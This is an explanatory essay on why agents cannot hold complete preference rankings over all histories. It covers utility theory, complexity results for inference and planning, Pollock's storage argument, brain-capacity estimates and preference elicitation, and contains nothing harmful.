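# Why agents cannot rank every possible history, and how they decide with partial preferences

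## What would it mean to rank every possible history?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose among options when it is unsure what each will lead to. On the standard account, a rational agent has a complete ranking of everything that could happen and chooses the option that does best by that ranking, given how likely each result is. No real agent has a complete ranking, because too many things could happen. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have therefore also studied what agents could use instead, and how an agent fares when its ranking has gaps.

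### Variables, outcomes and histories

A variable, sometimes called an attribute, is a feature of the world that can take two or more values, such as whether it is raining or which of five trains someone catches. An outcome gives a value to every variable in a decision problem. A history is an outcome that gives every variable a value at every time step.

The number of possible histories grows quickly. A house might have ten features its owner cares about, each with two possible values, such as whether the heating is on, the front door is locked, or someone is in. The house can then be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Any state can in principle follow any other, so ten hourly steps give 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 1.3×10³⁰. A computer checking a billion histories a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Either an eleventh two-valued feature or an eleventh hour would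 multiply the number by another 1,024. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar example in its chapter *Bounded Rationality*, where a world with 100 possible states at each step has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, histories of length ten. Physical law excludes some combinations, but seldom enough to make ranking the rest feasible.

### Preferences, ties and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as an agent preferring X to Y. Theorists usually start from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽, because they can define the others from it. An agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent between them if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has not ranked the pair.

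Two properties turn such a relation into a ranking:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A relation with both properties is a complete preference ordering. It ranks all the outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed.

Indifference between two options, which means ranking them as equally good, is easy to confuse with a gap, which means not ranking them at all. Suppose Ana is indifferent between two jobs, and the first employer then adds a small bonus, which she likes. By transitivity, she must now prefer the first job, because the improved offer is better than one she considers exactly as good as the second job. If she had never ranked the two jobs, she could prefer the first job with the bonus to the first job without it and still not rank either version against the second job.

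Well-known examples show that real people's preferences can violate both transitivity and completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure of transitivity with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup one grain sweeter than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between every adjacent pair yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Completeness fails more often, and the failure is often harmless. Someone who must pick one of five objects and knows that she likes A best doesn't need to rank the other four.

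Gaps also have different causes. An agent may not have thought about a pair, but there can be a single answer it would reach on reflection. For another pair, reflection might lead to any of several answers. An agent may also be unable to compare a pair at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Whether a rational agent may leave such pairs unranked is disputed.

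### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Agents seldom choose an outcome directly. They choose a gamble, which is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which an agent's preferences over gambles can be represented by one number per outcome. They took the probabilities as known. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity, now applied to all gambles. The third is continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth is independence, which means that A is at least as good as B exactly when a 30% chance of A is at least as good as a 30% chance of B, with the other 70% the same in both gambles. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

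For any agent that meets these conditions there is a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. For a gamble with outcomes o₁, …, oₖ and probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, that is

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ).

The numbers come from the agent's preferences, by a method that is simple to follow in a small case. For example, an agent might like a concert best, an evening at home least, and dinner out somewhere in between. The concert gets 1 and the evening at home gets 0. To find dinner's number, we look for the gamble between the concert and home that the agent finds exactly as good as having dinner for sure. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the concert, dinner gets 0.7.

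Only the choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, home, dinner and concert have utilities of 20, 90 and 120, and the agent still ranks every gamble the same way. This is what it means for a utility function to be unique up to scale and zero point, as temperature is in Celsius and Fahrenheit. "Dinner is worth 70% of the concert" is therefore meaningless, because the figure is 75% on the second scale. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales, so it is meaningful to say that the step from home to dinner is 7/3 times the step from dinner to the concert.

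This theorem assumes completeness. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) stress this in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, and quote von Neumann and Morgenstern asking the reader to accept, for the moment, an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". The statistician Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities from preferences as well, but his first axiom also assumes that the agent can compare any two acts. So neither theorem is evidence that agents have complete preferences. For the owner of the house, the assumption covers every gamble over 2¹⁰⁰ histories, and the resulting utility function gives each history a number, two of which the owner can choose freely.

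### A ranking can exist without anyone holding it

The theorem is a claim that something exists mathematically, and proving that a thing exists is easier than finding it. In 1913, for example, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either White has a strategy that always wins, or Black has one, or each side can force a draw. But a player can't use the proof to choose a move.

An agent also doesn't have to store a ranking to have one. The one-line rule "the fewer hours the heating runs in an empty house, the better" completely orders all 1.3×10³⁰ histories, with many ties. The owner holds the rule, and any comparison follows from it.

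An agent can also have a ranking in the weaker sense that its choices fit one. *Bounded Rationality* makes clear that the rule to maximise expected utility specifies which act to choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. A person who brushes her teeth out of habit may be doing exactly what a full calculation would recommend, with almost no effort. But an agent's choices do little to determine a ranking of histories. Over a lifetime it makes only a tiny fraction of the choices that a complete ranking covers, so a great many rankings fit its behaviour equally well, and an observer who attributes one of them to the agent is supplying most of that ranking.

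### Four tasks that can be intractable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows at most as a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. When someone writes that a complete ranking is intractable, however, they may have any of four tasks in mind:

1. storing the preferences, or stating them to somebody else;
2. computing the utility of one given history;
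3. choosing the best of the available options;
4. checking that a set of stated preferences is consistent, meaning that at least one ranking satisfies all of them.

A problem can be easy in one of these respects and very hard in another. Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip through 20 addresses. There are about 6×10¹⁶ possible trips. To state the preferences, the courier needs only a table of 190 distances and the words "shorter is better". To find the utility of a given trip, the courier adds up 20 numbers. Choosing the best trip is much harder. This is the travelling salesman problem, which computer scientists have worked on for decades.

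How hard it is to check the courier's preferences for consistency depends on how the courier states them. If the courier compares whole trips two at a time, a checker can draw an arrow from the better trip to the worse one for each comparison and look for a loop. This takes time roughly proportional to the number of comparisons. But if the courier states general rules, such as "all else being equal, the bakery before the bank", a single rule stands for so many arrows that a checker can't practically draw them all.

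### Grades of difficulty

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. Alphabetizing a list of names takes polynomial time. With a simple method, doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the time. Exponential growth is much faster, and in the simplest case each added variable doubles the work. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

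NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where, if the answer is yes, there is a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full one takes seconds. The courier's problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

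#P (read "sharp P") is about counting solutions. Suppose a manager has a table that shows which workers can cover which shifts, with as many workers as shifts. Finding one way to fill all the shifts takes polynomial time. Counting all the ways to fill them is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting matters to decision theory because working out the probability of an event often means adding up the weights of all the cases in which it happens.

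PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example comes from the word game Geography, in which players take turns naming a place that begins with the last letter of the previous one, without repeats. If the last-letter rule is replaced by an arbitrary list of which names may follow which, deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The first player needs a move that leaves a further move available whatever the opponent replies, and so on to the end of the game.

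All of these labels describe the worst case. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes that modern tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of the travelling salesman problem and others like it. Fortnow treats a proof of hardness as a reason to try other approaches.

### How P versus NP stands

If P equalled NP, the courier's problem and every other problem in NP would have polynomial-time algorithms. Nearly all claims that a problem is intractable therefore rest on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, or on a stronger one. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard, #P-hard or PSPACE-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

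The conjecture that P ≠ NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) for Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes the conjecture but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Basu and Sabin report that Scott Aaronson is equally sure that P ≠ NP but expects a proof before long. Either answer could matter less in practice than people expect, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and programs could still handle the cases people care about well if P ≠ NP.

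Two related questions were settled that autumn. On 23 November the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The manager's count of shift plans is an example of a permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. The proofs show that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent for tables in general. Ordinary algorithms can do more than add and multiply, so the result leaves P versus NP open, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% in response to the news.

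The other result went against the conjectures. It concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists had long known was a stronger and riskier assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed an even stronger version among the assumptions that nobody could be completely confident in, but thought a disproof unlikely in the near future. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published its own. The new algorithms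 still take more than polynomial time, but the exponent grows a little more slowly than n.

This does not affect results that need only P ≠ NP. A claim, derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that some decision problem takes fully exponential time has lost its support, although it may still be true. The best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could hold an input that large.

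## How much would an agent have to store or be asked?

### Counting rankings

A memory of k bits, each 0 or 1, can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, so the memory needed to store a ranking depends on how many rankings are possible. Without ties, three outcomes can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Two bits can distinguish only four possibilities, so storing one of the six orders takes three bits. N outcomes can be ranked in N! orders (N factorial, which is N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so a memory that can store any one of them needs at least log₂(N!) bits.

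The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log₂(N!) is log₂1 + log₂2 + … + log₂N. Replacing this sum by the area under the logarithm curve gives a close approximation for large N:

log₂(N!) ≈ N·log₂(N) − 1.44N.

The first term is the size of a plain table that lists each outcome's position in the ranking. The second is how much a more compact encoding could save, given that no two outcomes share a position. Ten two-valued variables give 1,024 outcomes. The plain table then takes 10,240 bits and the minimum is about 8,770, so compact encoding saves only about 14%. Allowing ties adds about half a bit per outcome to the minimum.

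Storing an arbitrary ranking of all the combinations of 20 two-valued variables takes about 19 million bits, the size of a digital photograph. With 30 variables it takes about 31 billion bits, the size of a digital film, and each further variable slightly more than doubles the total. For the house with ten features and ten hourly steps, an arbitrary ranking of the 2¹⁰⁰ histories would take about 1.2×10³² bits.

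### Pollock's argument against storing a ranking

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, used numbers like these to argue that an agent can't store its values as a preference ranking. Economists often start from rankings because people can tell which of two things they prefer but can't tell by introspection what number to assign each. Pollock accepts the theorems that derive such numbers from preferences over gambles, but he argues that in a complex environment nobody could build an agent that stores a ranking and computes the numbers from it.

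The items in Pollock's ranking are partial descriptions of the world, such as "it is raining and the umbrella is at home". He generously supposes that 300 two-valued variables describe everything relevant, which gives 600 simple features, one for each value. He then tries to make the ranking small enough to store.

In the simplest version, the agent ranks every description. There are 2³⁰⁰ complete descriptions alone, or about 2×10⁹⁰, while Pollock estimates that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

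Most features don't matter to the agent, so Pollock next leaves out every description that contains nothing of value. Even if only 30 of the 600 features have value in themselves, this removes almost no descriptions, because any description that includes one of the 30 stays in the ranking, whatever else it includes. For example, "ice cream on a Tuesday" and "ice cream on a Tuesday in a blue shirt" both have to be ranked.

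An agent can store less if it assumes by default that adding a neutral feature changes nothing. "Ice cream on a Tuesday" then gets the same place in the ranking as "ice cream", and the agent needs entries only for combinations of features that have value. It can add an entry wherever a neutral feature does make a difference. But every combination of valued features still needs its own entry, because the positions of two things in a ranking don't determine the position of the pair. Suppose someone prefers coffee to a pastry and a pastry to a newspaper. They would prefer coffee to the pastry and newspaper together if the three are worth 5, 3 and 1, but not if they are worth 5, 4 and 3, even though the single items are ranked the same way in both cases.

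Pollock's figures contain several errors. The count of all descriptions includes contradictory ones, such as those in which it is both raining and not raining. The number of valued features changes from 30 to 60 partway through, and later from 150 to 300. Pollock also gives 2⁶⁰ as about 8×10¹⁹, when it is about 1.2×10¹⁸. The corrected figures below assume that each valued feature belongs to a different variable.

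| Quantity | Printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| All partial descriptions | 2⁶⁰⁰ | 3³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4×10¹⁴³ |
| Share saved by dropping valueless descriptions | 2⁻⁶⁰ | (2/3)³⁰ ≈ 5 in a million |
| Entries left with 30 valued features | 2⁶⁰ | 2³⁰ ≈ 1.1 billion |
| Entries left with 150 valued features | 2³⁰⁰ | 2¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.4×10⁴⁵ |

Perhaps Pollock doubled the 30 because both values of a variable can matter, as when rain is bad and sunshine is good. But each variable can then take either value or go unmentioned, so the third row should be 3³⁰, or about 2×10¹⁴. On either reading, the ranking for 150 features has fewer entries than the universe has particles, contrary to Pollock's claim. Whether it is still too big depends on how much an agent can remember.

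### How much can a brain hold?

Pollock relied on a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who put human memory at around 10⁹ bits. Storing an arbitrary ranking of 2³⁰ entries takes about 31 times as many bits. Many newer estimates of human memory are much higher than Landauer's.

One method is to count synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each and get 5×10¹⁴ bits. They call this a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain. Measurements give some support to the figure of 5 bits. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, compared the sizes of paired synapses that join the same two nerve fibres and so have the same history of activity.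 The typical difference within a pair, estimated from only ten pairs, indicates how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. At that precision, the 288 synapses they sampled from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fell into 24 distinguishable sizes, which gives between 4.1 and 4.6 bits per synapse.

A brain could store information in the pattern of connections between neurons as well as in the strengths of those connections. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts both the possible locations of a synapse and its possible strengths. *Cellular computation and cognition* gives a deliberately extreme figure of 10²⁰ bits, the size of a full table of connections if any of 10¹⁰ cortical neurons could connect to any other.

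Other evidence suggests a much lower number. Zheng and Meister find that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second in tasks ranging from typing to memorising packs of cards. According to Scientific American, they conclude that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive. Ten bits per second for 80 years comes to about 2.5×10¹⁰ bits, a little less than it takes to store an arbitrary ranking for thirty variables.

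| Estimate of memory | Bits | Most two-valued variables whose outcomes it could rank arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, 1986 | 10⁹ | 25 |
| 10 bits per second for 80 years | 2.5×10¹⁰ | 29 |
| All synapses, Zheng and Meister | 5×10¹⁴ | 43 |
| All possible connections, *Cellular computation and cognition* | 10²⁰ | 60 |

The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred billion, but the last column only goes from 25 to 60. Pollock's argument about 30 features therefore depends on which estimate is right. By the synapse count, a brain could store such a ranking thousands of times over. His argument about 150 features holds under every estimate, because that ranking would take about 2×10⁴⁷ bits. *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025) calls the published estimates of brain capacity "very disparate" and notes that other parts of the cell, including DNA and RNA, might hold far more than synapses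 do. But a brain has only about 10²⁶ atoms, so each would have to store some 10²¹ bits.

Pollock assumes that people value at least 150 separate features, but offers no evidence beyond remarking that the real number is probably orders of magnitude higher. The assumption seems safe, because the argument requires only 61 features even on the most generous estimate, and a person choosing where to live might value nearly that many in the house and neighbourhood alone.

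### A database of values with exceptions

Pollock's alternative is to store numbers for simple features and compute the rest. The agent looks up a description as follows:

- A feature without an entry counts as zero.
- The value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts.
- If the combination has an entry of its own, that entry replaces the sum.

Pollock's example is vanilla ice cream, which is much less enjoyable straight after a dill pickle. Suppose ice cream has a value of 5 and pickles have no entry. The sum for a pickle followed by ice cream would be 5, which is too high, so the agent stores a separate value of 1 for the combination. It doesn't need more entries for details that make no difference to the value, such as the day of the week or the shirt the agent is wearing.

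Entries can overlap. Suppose ice cream with chocolate sauce has an entry of 8, and someone offers the agent ice cream with both sauce and a pickle. Adding 8 to the 1 for ice cream with a pickle would count the ice cream twice, so the agent subtracts its value of 5 once and gets 1 + 8 − 5 = 4. The pickle lowers the ice cream's value by 4 and the sauce raises it by 3. If 4 is also wrong, the trio gets its own entry. The agent handles longer overlaps the same way, by adding and subtracting shared parts.

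For 150 two-valued variables, Pollock estimates that the database needs about 300 entries, and calls the contrast with the ranking "the difference between the trivial and the impossible". Quantities that vary continuously, such as how far away the ice cream is, would make a ranking infinitely long, but the database can store a formula for them in place of a number.

The size of the database depends on how many exceptions it has to store. Among 150 features there are 11,175 pairs and 551,300 trios. Even if every pair and trio needed its own entry, the whole database would have fewer than 600,000 entries and would fit easily on a phone. It becomes unmanageable only if large groups of features keep interacting in ways that their smaller groups don't predict. Pollock argues that an agent may assume they don't until it has reason to think they do, because people reason about causes in the same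 way. Someone who knows that ice cream gives them pleasure expects it to do so in a new restaurant, unless they have reason to think the restaurant interferes. This justifies starting with the assumption, but how often it fails in practice is an empirical question.

A missing entry in the database can mean either that the sum is right for that combination or that the agent has no idea what the combination is worth. Pollock acknowledges both meanings and has the agent use the sum either way. The agent always gets an answer, but it can't tell from the database alone which answers are guesses.

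People can't introspect these numbers, which raises the question of where they come from. Pollock compares values to lengths. Most people can see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, so the mind must represent length by something that behaves like a number. Pollock thinks it represents how much we like a situation in a similar way. In his 2006 book *Thinking about Acting*, he again calls it "computationally impossible" to base values on preferences.

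Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that computational considerations, including efficiency, can't settle whether the mind's basic motivating states attach to single things, as desires do, or compare things, as preferences do. He leans towards preferences because they make some observed patterns in people's decisions easier to explain.

Pollock is also wrong to suggest that only numbers can make preferences compact enough to store. An agent could list 150 variables in order of importance, note which value of each it prefers, and compare any two outcomes by the first variable on which they differ, much as a dictionary orders words. That ranks all 2¹⁵⁰ outcomes without numerical values. Few people's preferences are so rigid, but CP-nets compress comparisons more flexibly by stating preferences over each variable given the values of others. Pollock's argument rules out storing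 a list of ranked combinations, but the compact replacement could consist of either numbers or rules about preferences.

### How many questions would it take?

A program that acts for someone else, such as one that plans a firm's deliveries, has to find out what that person wants. Craig Boutilier (1994) pointed out in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* that establishing a user's full preference ranking takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, even "in the most fortunate circumstances". Possible worlds are what the previous section called outcomes, so the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of variables.

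If the questioner guesses the whole ranking correctly, confirming that each outcome beats the next takes only N − 1 comparisons. But a yes/no answer provides at most one bit, so if the user might have any ranking, some users will have to answer at least log₂(N!) questions, which matches the storage bound. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and ten outcomes have 3.6 million possible rankings, so twenty questions won't always be enough to rank them.

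For ten two-valued variables, the minimum is 8,770 questions. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small groups and then combines them, never needs more than 9,217, so no other method could do much better. At one question a second, nonstop, ten variables would take about two and a half hours, twenty would take more than seven months, and thirty would take nearly a thousand years.

So the number of questions usually becomes impractical before the amount of storage does. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, considers a diner whose moderately sized menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 combinations. An arbitrary ranking of 400,000 meals would take up less than a megabyte, but a waiter would have to ask almost seven million questions to learn it. Thomason doubts that the diner has a total ordering of the meals. People in restaurants tend to settle quickly on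 something reasonably good, think of a few alternatives and compare those with it.

Finding the best option takes fewer comparisons than ranking every option. Finding the best of five objects takes four comparisons, while ranking all five can take seven. The difference is larger with 400,000 meals, but finding the best one still takes 399,999 comparisons if the agent knows nothing about how the meals relate to each other.

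The number falls much further if the user's values have structure. Suppose they add up across 150 features, as in Pollock's database without exceptions. The questioner can then find each feature's value by asking the user to choose between the feature and various gambles, halving the range of possible values after each answer. Seven answers narrow a value to one part in 128, so about 1,050 answers cover all 150 features. But checking that values add up for every pair of features would take at least another 11,175 questions, and every trio would need checking after that. In practice, the questioner has to assume that values add up until the user objects.

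Boutilier proposes a default of this kind for statements of preference. A user might tell the program to deliver parts within 24 hours, except when the customer's account is overdue, unless the customer is important enough. The program then assumes that the user has no other preferences. Boutilier compares this with describing an action by what it changes, without listing everything that stays the same. The user makes one statement for each thing they care about instead of answering a question about every outcome. But the program may treat something the user forgot to mention as something they don't mind.

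The difficulty of the questions matters as well as their number. Boutilier notes that users may not have the answers at hand, or may be unsure of them. Someone asked to choose between a guaranteed delivery on Thursday and a 70% chance of one on Tuesday may make up an answer on the spot, and might give a different one the next day. Extra questions can help detect this, but they take more time. Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling* covers elicitation together with how preferences are represented and reasoned about, which makes sense because how a program stores preferences determines which questions are worth asking.

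### Can a short formula rank everything?

An objection to all these figures is that an agent can rank outcomes without listing them. The courier's table of distances takes only a few lines, yet it is enough to rank every round trip. A trained neural network takes a few gigabytes and can score any outcome it receives, including ones that never appeared in its training. The storage bound may therefore seem irrelevant.

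When there are many outcomes, only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ descriptions of at most b bits, and each describes at most one ranking. Programs of up to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, can therefore produce fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ rankings of the outcomes of ten two-valued variables. There are about 2⁸⁷⁶⁹ possible rankings, so fewer than one in 10²³¹ of them has a program that short. Choosing another programming language changes which rankings have short programs, but the same limit applies to how many do.

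The same limit applies to networks. A network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters contains 128 billion bits, enough to store any possible ranking of the outcomes described by 31 two-valued variables, but not 32. With a trillion such parameters, the limit is 38 variables. Both networks can score outcomes with thousands of variables, but they can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings, however well they are trained.

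So the objection succeeds for preferences with enough structure and fails for arbitrary ones. How much this helps Pollock's opponents depends on what real preferences are like, which the count doesn't measure. Nobody picks their preferences at random from all the possible rankings, and any ranking an agent stores must have a description roughly no larger than the agent's memory. The storage bound therefore proves that an agent with many variables and no gaps in its preferences must get most of its comparisons from some general rule, but it doesn't prove that real agents have gaps.

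The agent may not accept everything the rule implies. The rule "the fewer hours the heating runs in an empty house, the better" ranks a history in which the house burns down in the first hour, and is never heated again, among the best. The owner would reject that immediately and add an exception for fires. Each exception adds only a few bits, and most people would need quite a few exceptions. But the owner can add one only after noticing a bad comparison, and the rule implies far more comparisons than anyone could inspect.

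## Why is a short utility function still hard to act on?

The rule "the fewer hours the heating runs in an empty house, the better" is easy to apply to a finished history, because it only takes counting. But the owner chooses only actions, such as leaving the heating on when going out, and chance settles the rest of the history. To maximise expected utility, the owner has to work out how likely each result is and find the best policy, a rule for what to do after each thing the owner might observe. Both tasks can be intractable even when scoring a history is trivial.

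### Working out one probability

A full table of probabilities for 50 two-valued variables has 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁵. Programs often store a Bayesian network instead, which is a directed graph in which each variable has a small table of its probabilities, given the values of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it). If no variable has more than three parents, 50 tables with eight rows each are enough. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of warm weather, which makes both open windows and people in the street more likely. Once an agent knows it is warm, seeing an open window may not help it predict whether people are in the street, so the network needs no arrow between those two variables.

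Inference means using the network to calculate the probability of a variable's value, given what the agent has observed. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. It is also #P-hard, because a program that does inference can count solutions.

Suppose three friends each toss a coin to decide whether to come to dinner. The host wants at least one of them to come, but not all three. A network can represent this with a variable for each friend, one for each of the host's conditions, and a last one that is true if both conditions hold. Six of the eight possible guest lists meet both conditions, so the last variable is true with probability 6/8. Anyone who can calculate that probability can multiply it by 8 to get the number of acceptable guest lists. The same construction works for n friends and any list of conditions on three friends at a time. With many conditions, the last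 variable would need a huge table, so the network combines the conditions one at a time.

If the host's utility is 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, this probability is the expected utility of the dinner. The host can quickly score any single guest list, but calculating the expected utility is as hard as counting all the acceptable lists.

Dan Roth showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the acceptable lists is intractable even in very restricted cases, such as when no condition requires a friend to stay away. Inviting everybody then meets all the conditions, so finding one acceptable list is trivial, but counting all of them is still #P-hard.

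### Planning with a partial view

In a Markov decision process, an agent acts repeatedly in a world that is always in one of a set of states. The current state and the agent's action determine a numerical reward and the probability of each possible next state. The agent wants the highest expected total reward.

If the agent always knows the state, it can plan backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, then uses those values to find the best action one step earlier, and so on. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, this takes about 500,000 multiplications, although there are 10²⁰ possible histories.

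Planning is much harder if the agent sees only part of the state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) state the problem precisely in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The input is a set of tables listing the states, actions, observations, probabilities and rewards, and the problem is to decide whether any policy has an expected total reward above zero when the agent acts for as many steps as there are states.

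A policy may use everything the agent has observed so far, so even writing one down can be impractical. With two possible observations and 30 steps, a full table has more than two billion entries. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with short descriptions. Finding the best one is probably easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE, but even calculating the expected reward of one short policy is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

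Lusena and colleagues explain the difficulty for an agent without memory with a reduction from 3-SAT. The world goes through the conditions of a 3-SAT problem one at a time. The agent sees the name of a variable from the current condition and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the condition, the world moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the agent sees the condition's next variable. The agent earns 1 if it gets through all the conditions and nothing if it runs out of variables in any of them.

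The agent sees only the variable's name, so it must give the same answer every time that variable comes up. Its policy therefore assigns true or false to each variable, and it earns 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies every condition. Finding a successful policy is NP-hard, even though nothing in this world is random and testing a policy takes only one pass through the conditions.

An agent with memory could cheat by calling a variable true in one condition and false in another. To prove hardness for such agents, Lusena and colleagues use a problem in which the variables are set before the questions begin, alternately by the agent and at random. The agent has to plan for every random value, much as a Geography player plans for every reply. The problem also stores the value of one variable and cuts off all further reward if the agent contradicts it. The agent doesn't know which variable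 this is, so over enough rounds cheating stops being worthwhile.

### Plans with no time limit

A program could in principle try every policy if the number of steps is fixed, but some planning problems with no step limit are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that one such problem is determining whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state.

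The simplest case is an agent that observes nothing, so its plan is a list of actions. The question is whether some list brings the agent to a target state with a probability above 1/7. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) shows that this is undecidable even for one particular world with seven states and at most six actions, where only the starting probabilities vary between cases.

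Rote's proof encodes a puzzle about dominoes that have one word on the top half and another on the bottom. The player can use each domino any number of times, and must line them up so that the top and bottom rows read the same. For example, a domino with "a" over "ab" followed by one with "ba" over "a" makes both rows read "aba". No algorithm can tell for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists. In Rote's world, each action changes the probabilities in a way that corresponds to adding a domino, and the probability of reaching the target exceeds 1/7 exactly when the rows match.

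The result of Madani and colleagues also covers agents that discount later rewards: no algorithm can always decide whether the best total exceeds an exact threshold. This matters less in practice, because an agent that only needs a nearly optimal policy can ignore rewards that are far enough away. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step of delay multiplies them by 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. Madani and colleagues found that approximation is also undecidable without discounting.

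### Does approximation help?

A program can estimate a probability by simulation. If it simulates the dinner 10,000 times and counts how often the host's conditions hold, its estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the right answer. This method can fail when the agent needs a probability given something it has observed, because it has to discard every simulated case in which the observation didn't occur. If the observation has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of occurring, the agent will almost certainly have no cases left.

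Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this problem isn't specific to simulation. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, they showed that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller fixed error than always answering 0.5, which is never off by more than 0.5.

To see why, suppose the host had a better method. The host could use it to estimate the probability that the first friend comes, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, some acceptable guest list includes that friend, because otherwise the true probability would be 0. If the estimate is lower, some acceptable list leaves the friend out. The host fixes that choice and moves on to the next friend. After one estimate per friend, the host has an acceptable list if there is one, and has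 therefore solved 3-SAT.

Looser guarantees don't necessarily help. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several guarantees that people use in the hope of speed are still hard to meet in theory. But some agents may be able to do without calculating probabilities. The Princeton note *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that there are probably distributions that a program can sample from quickly even though it can't calculate their probabilities quickly.

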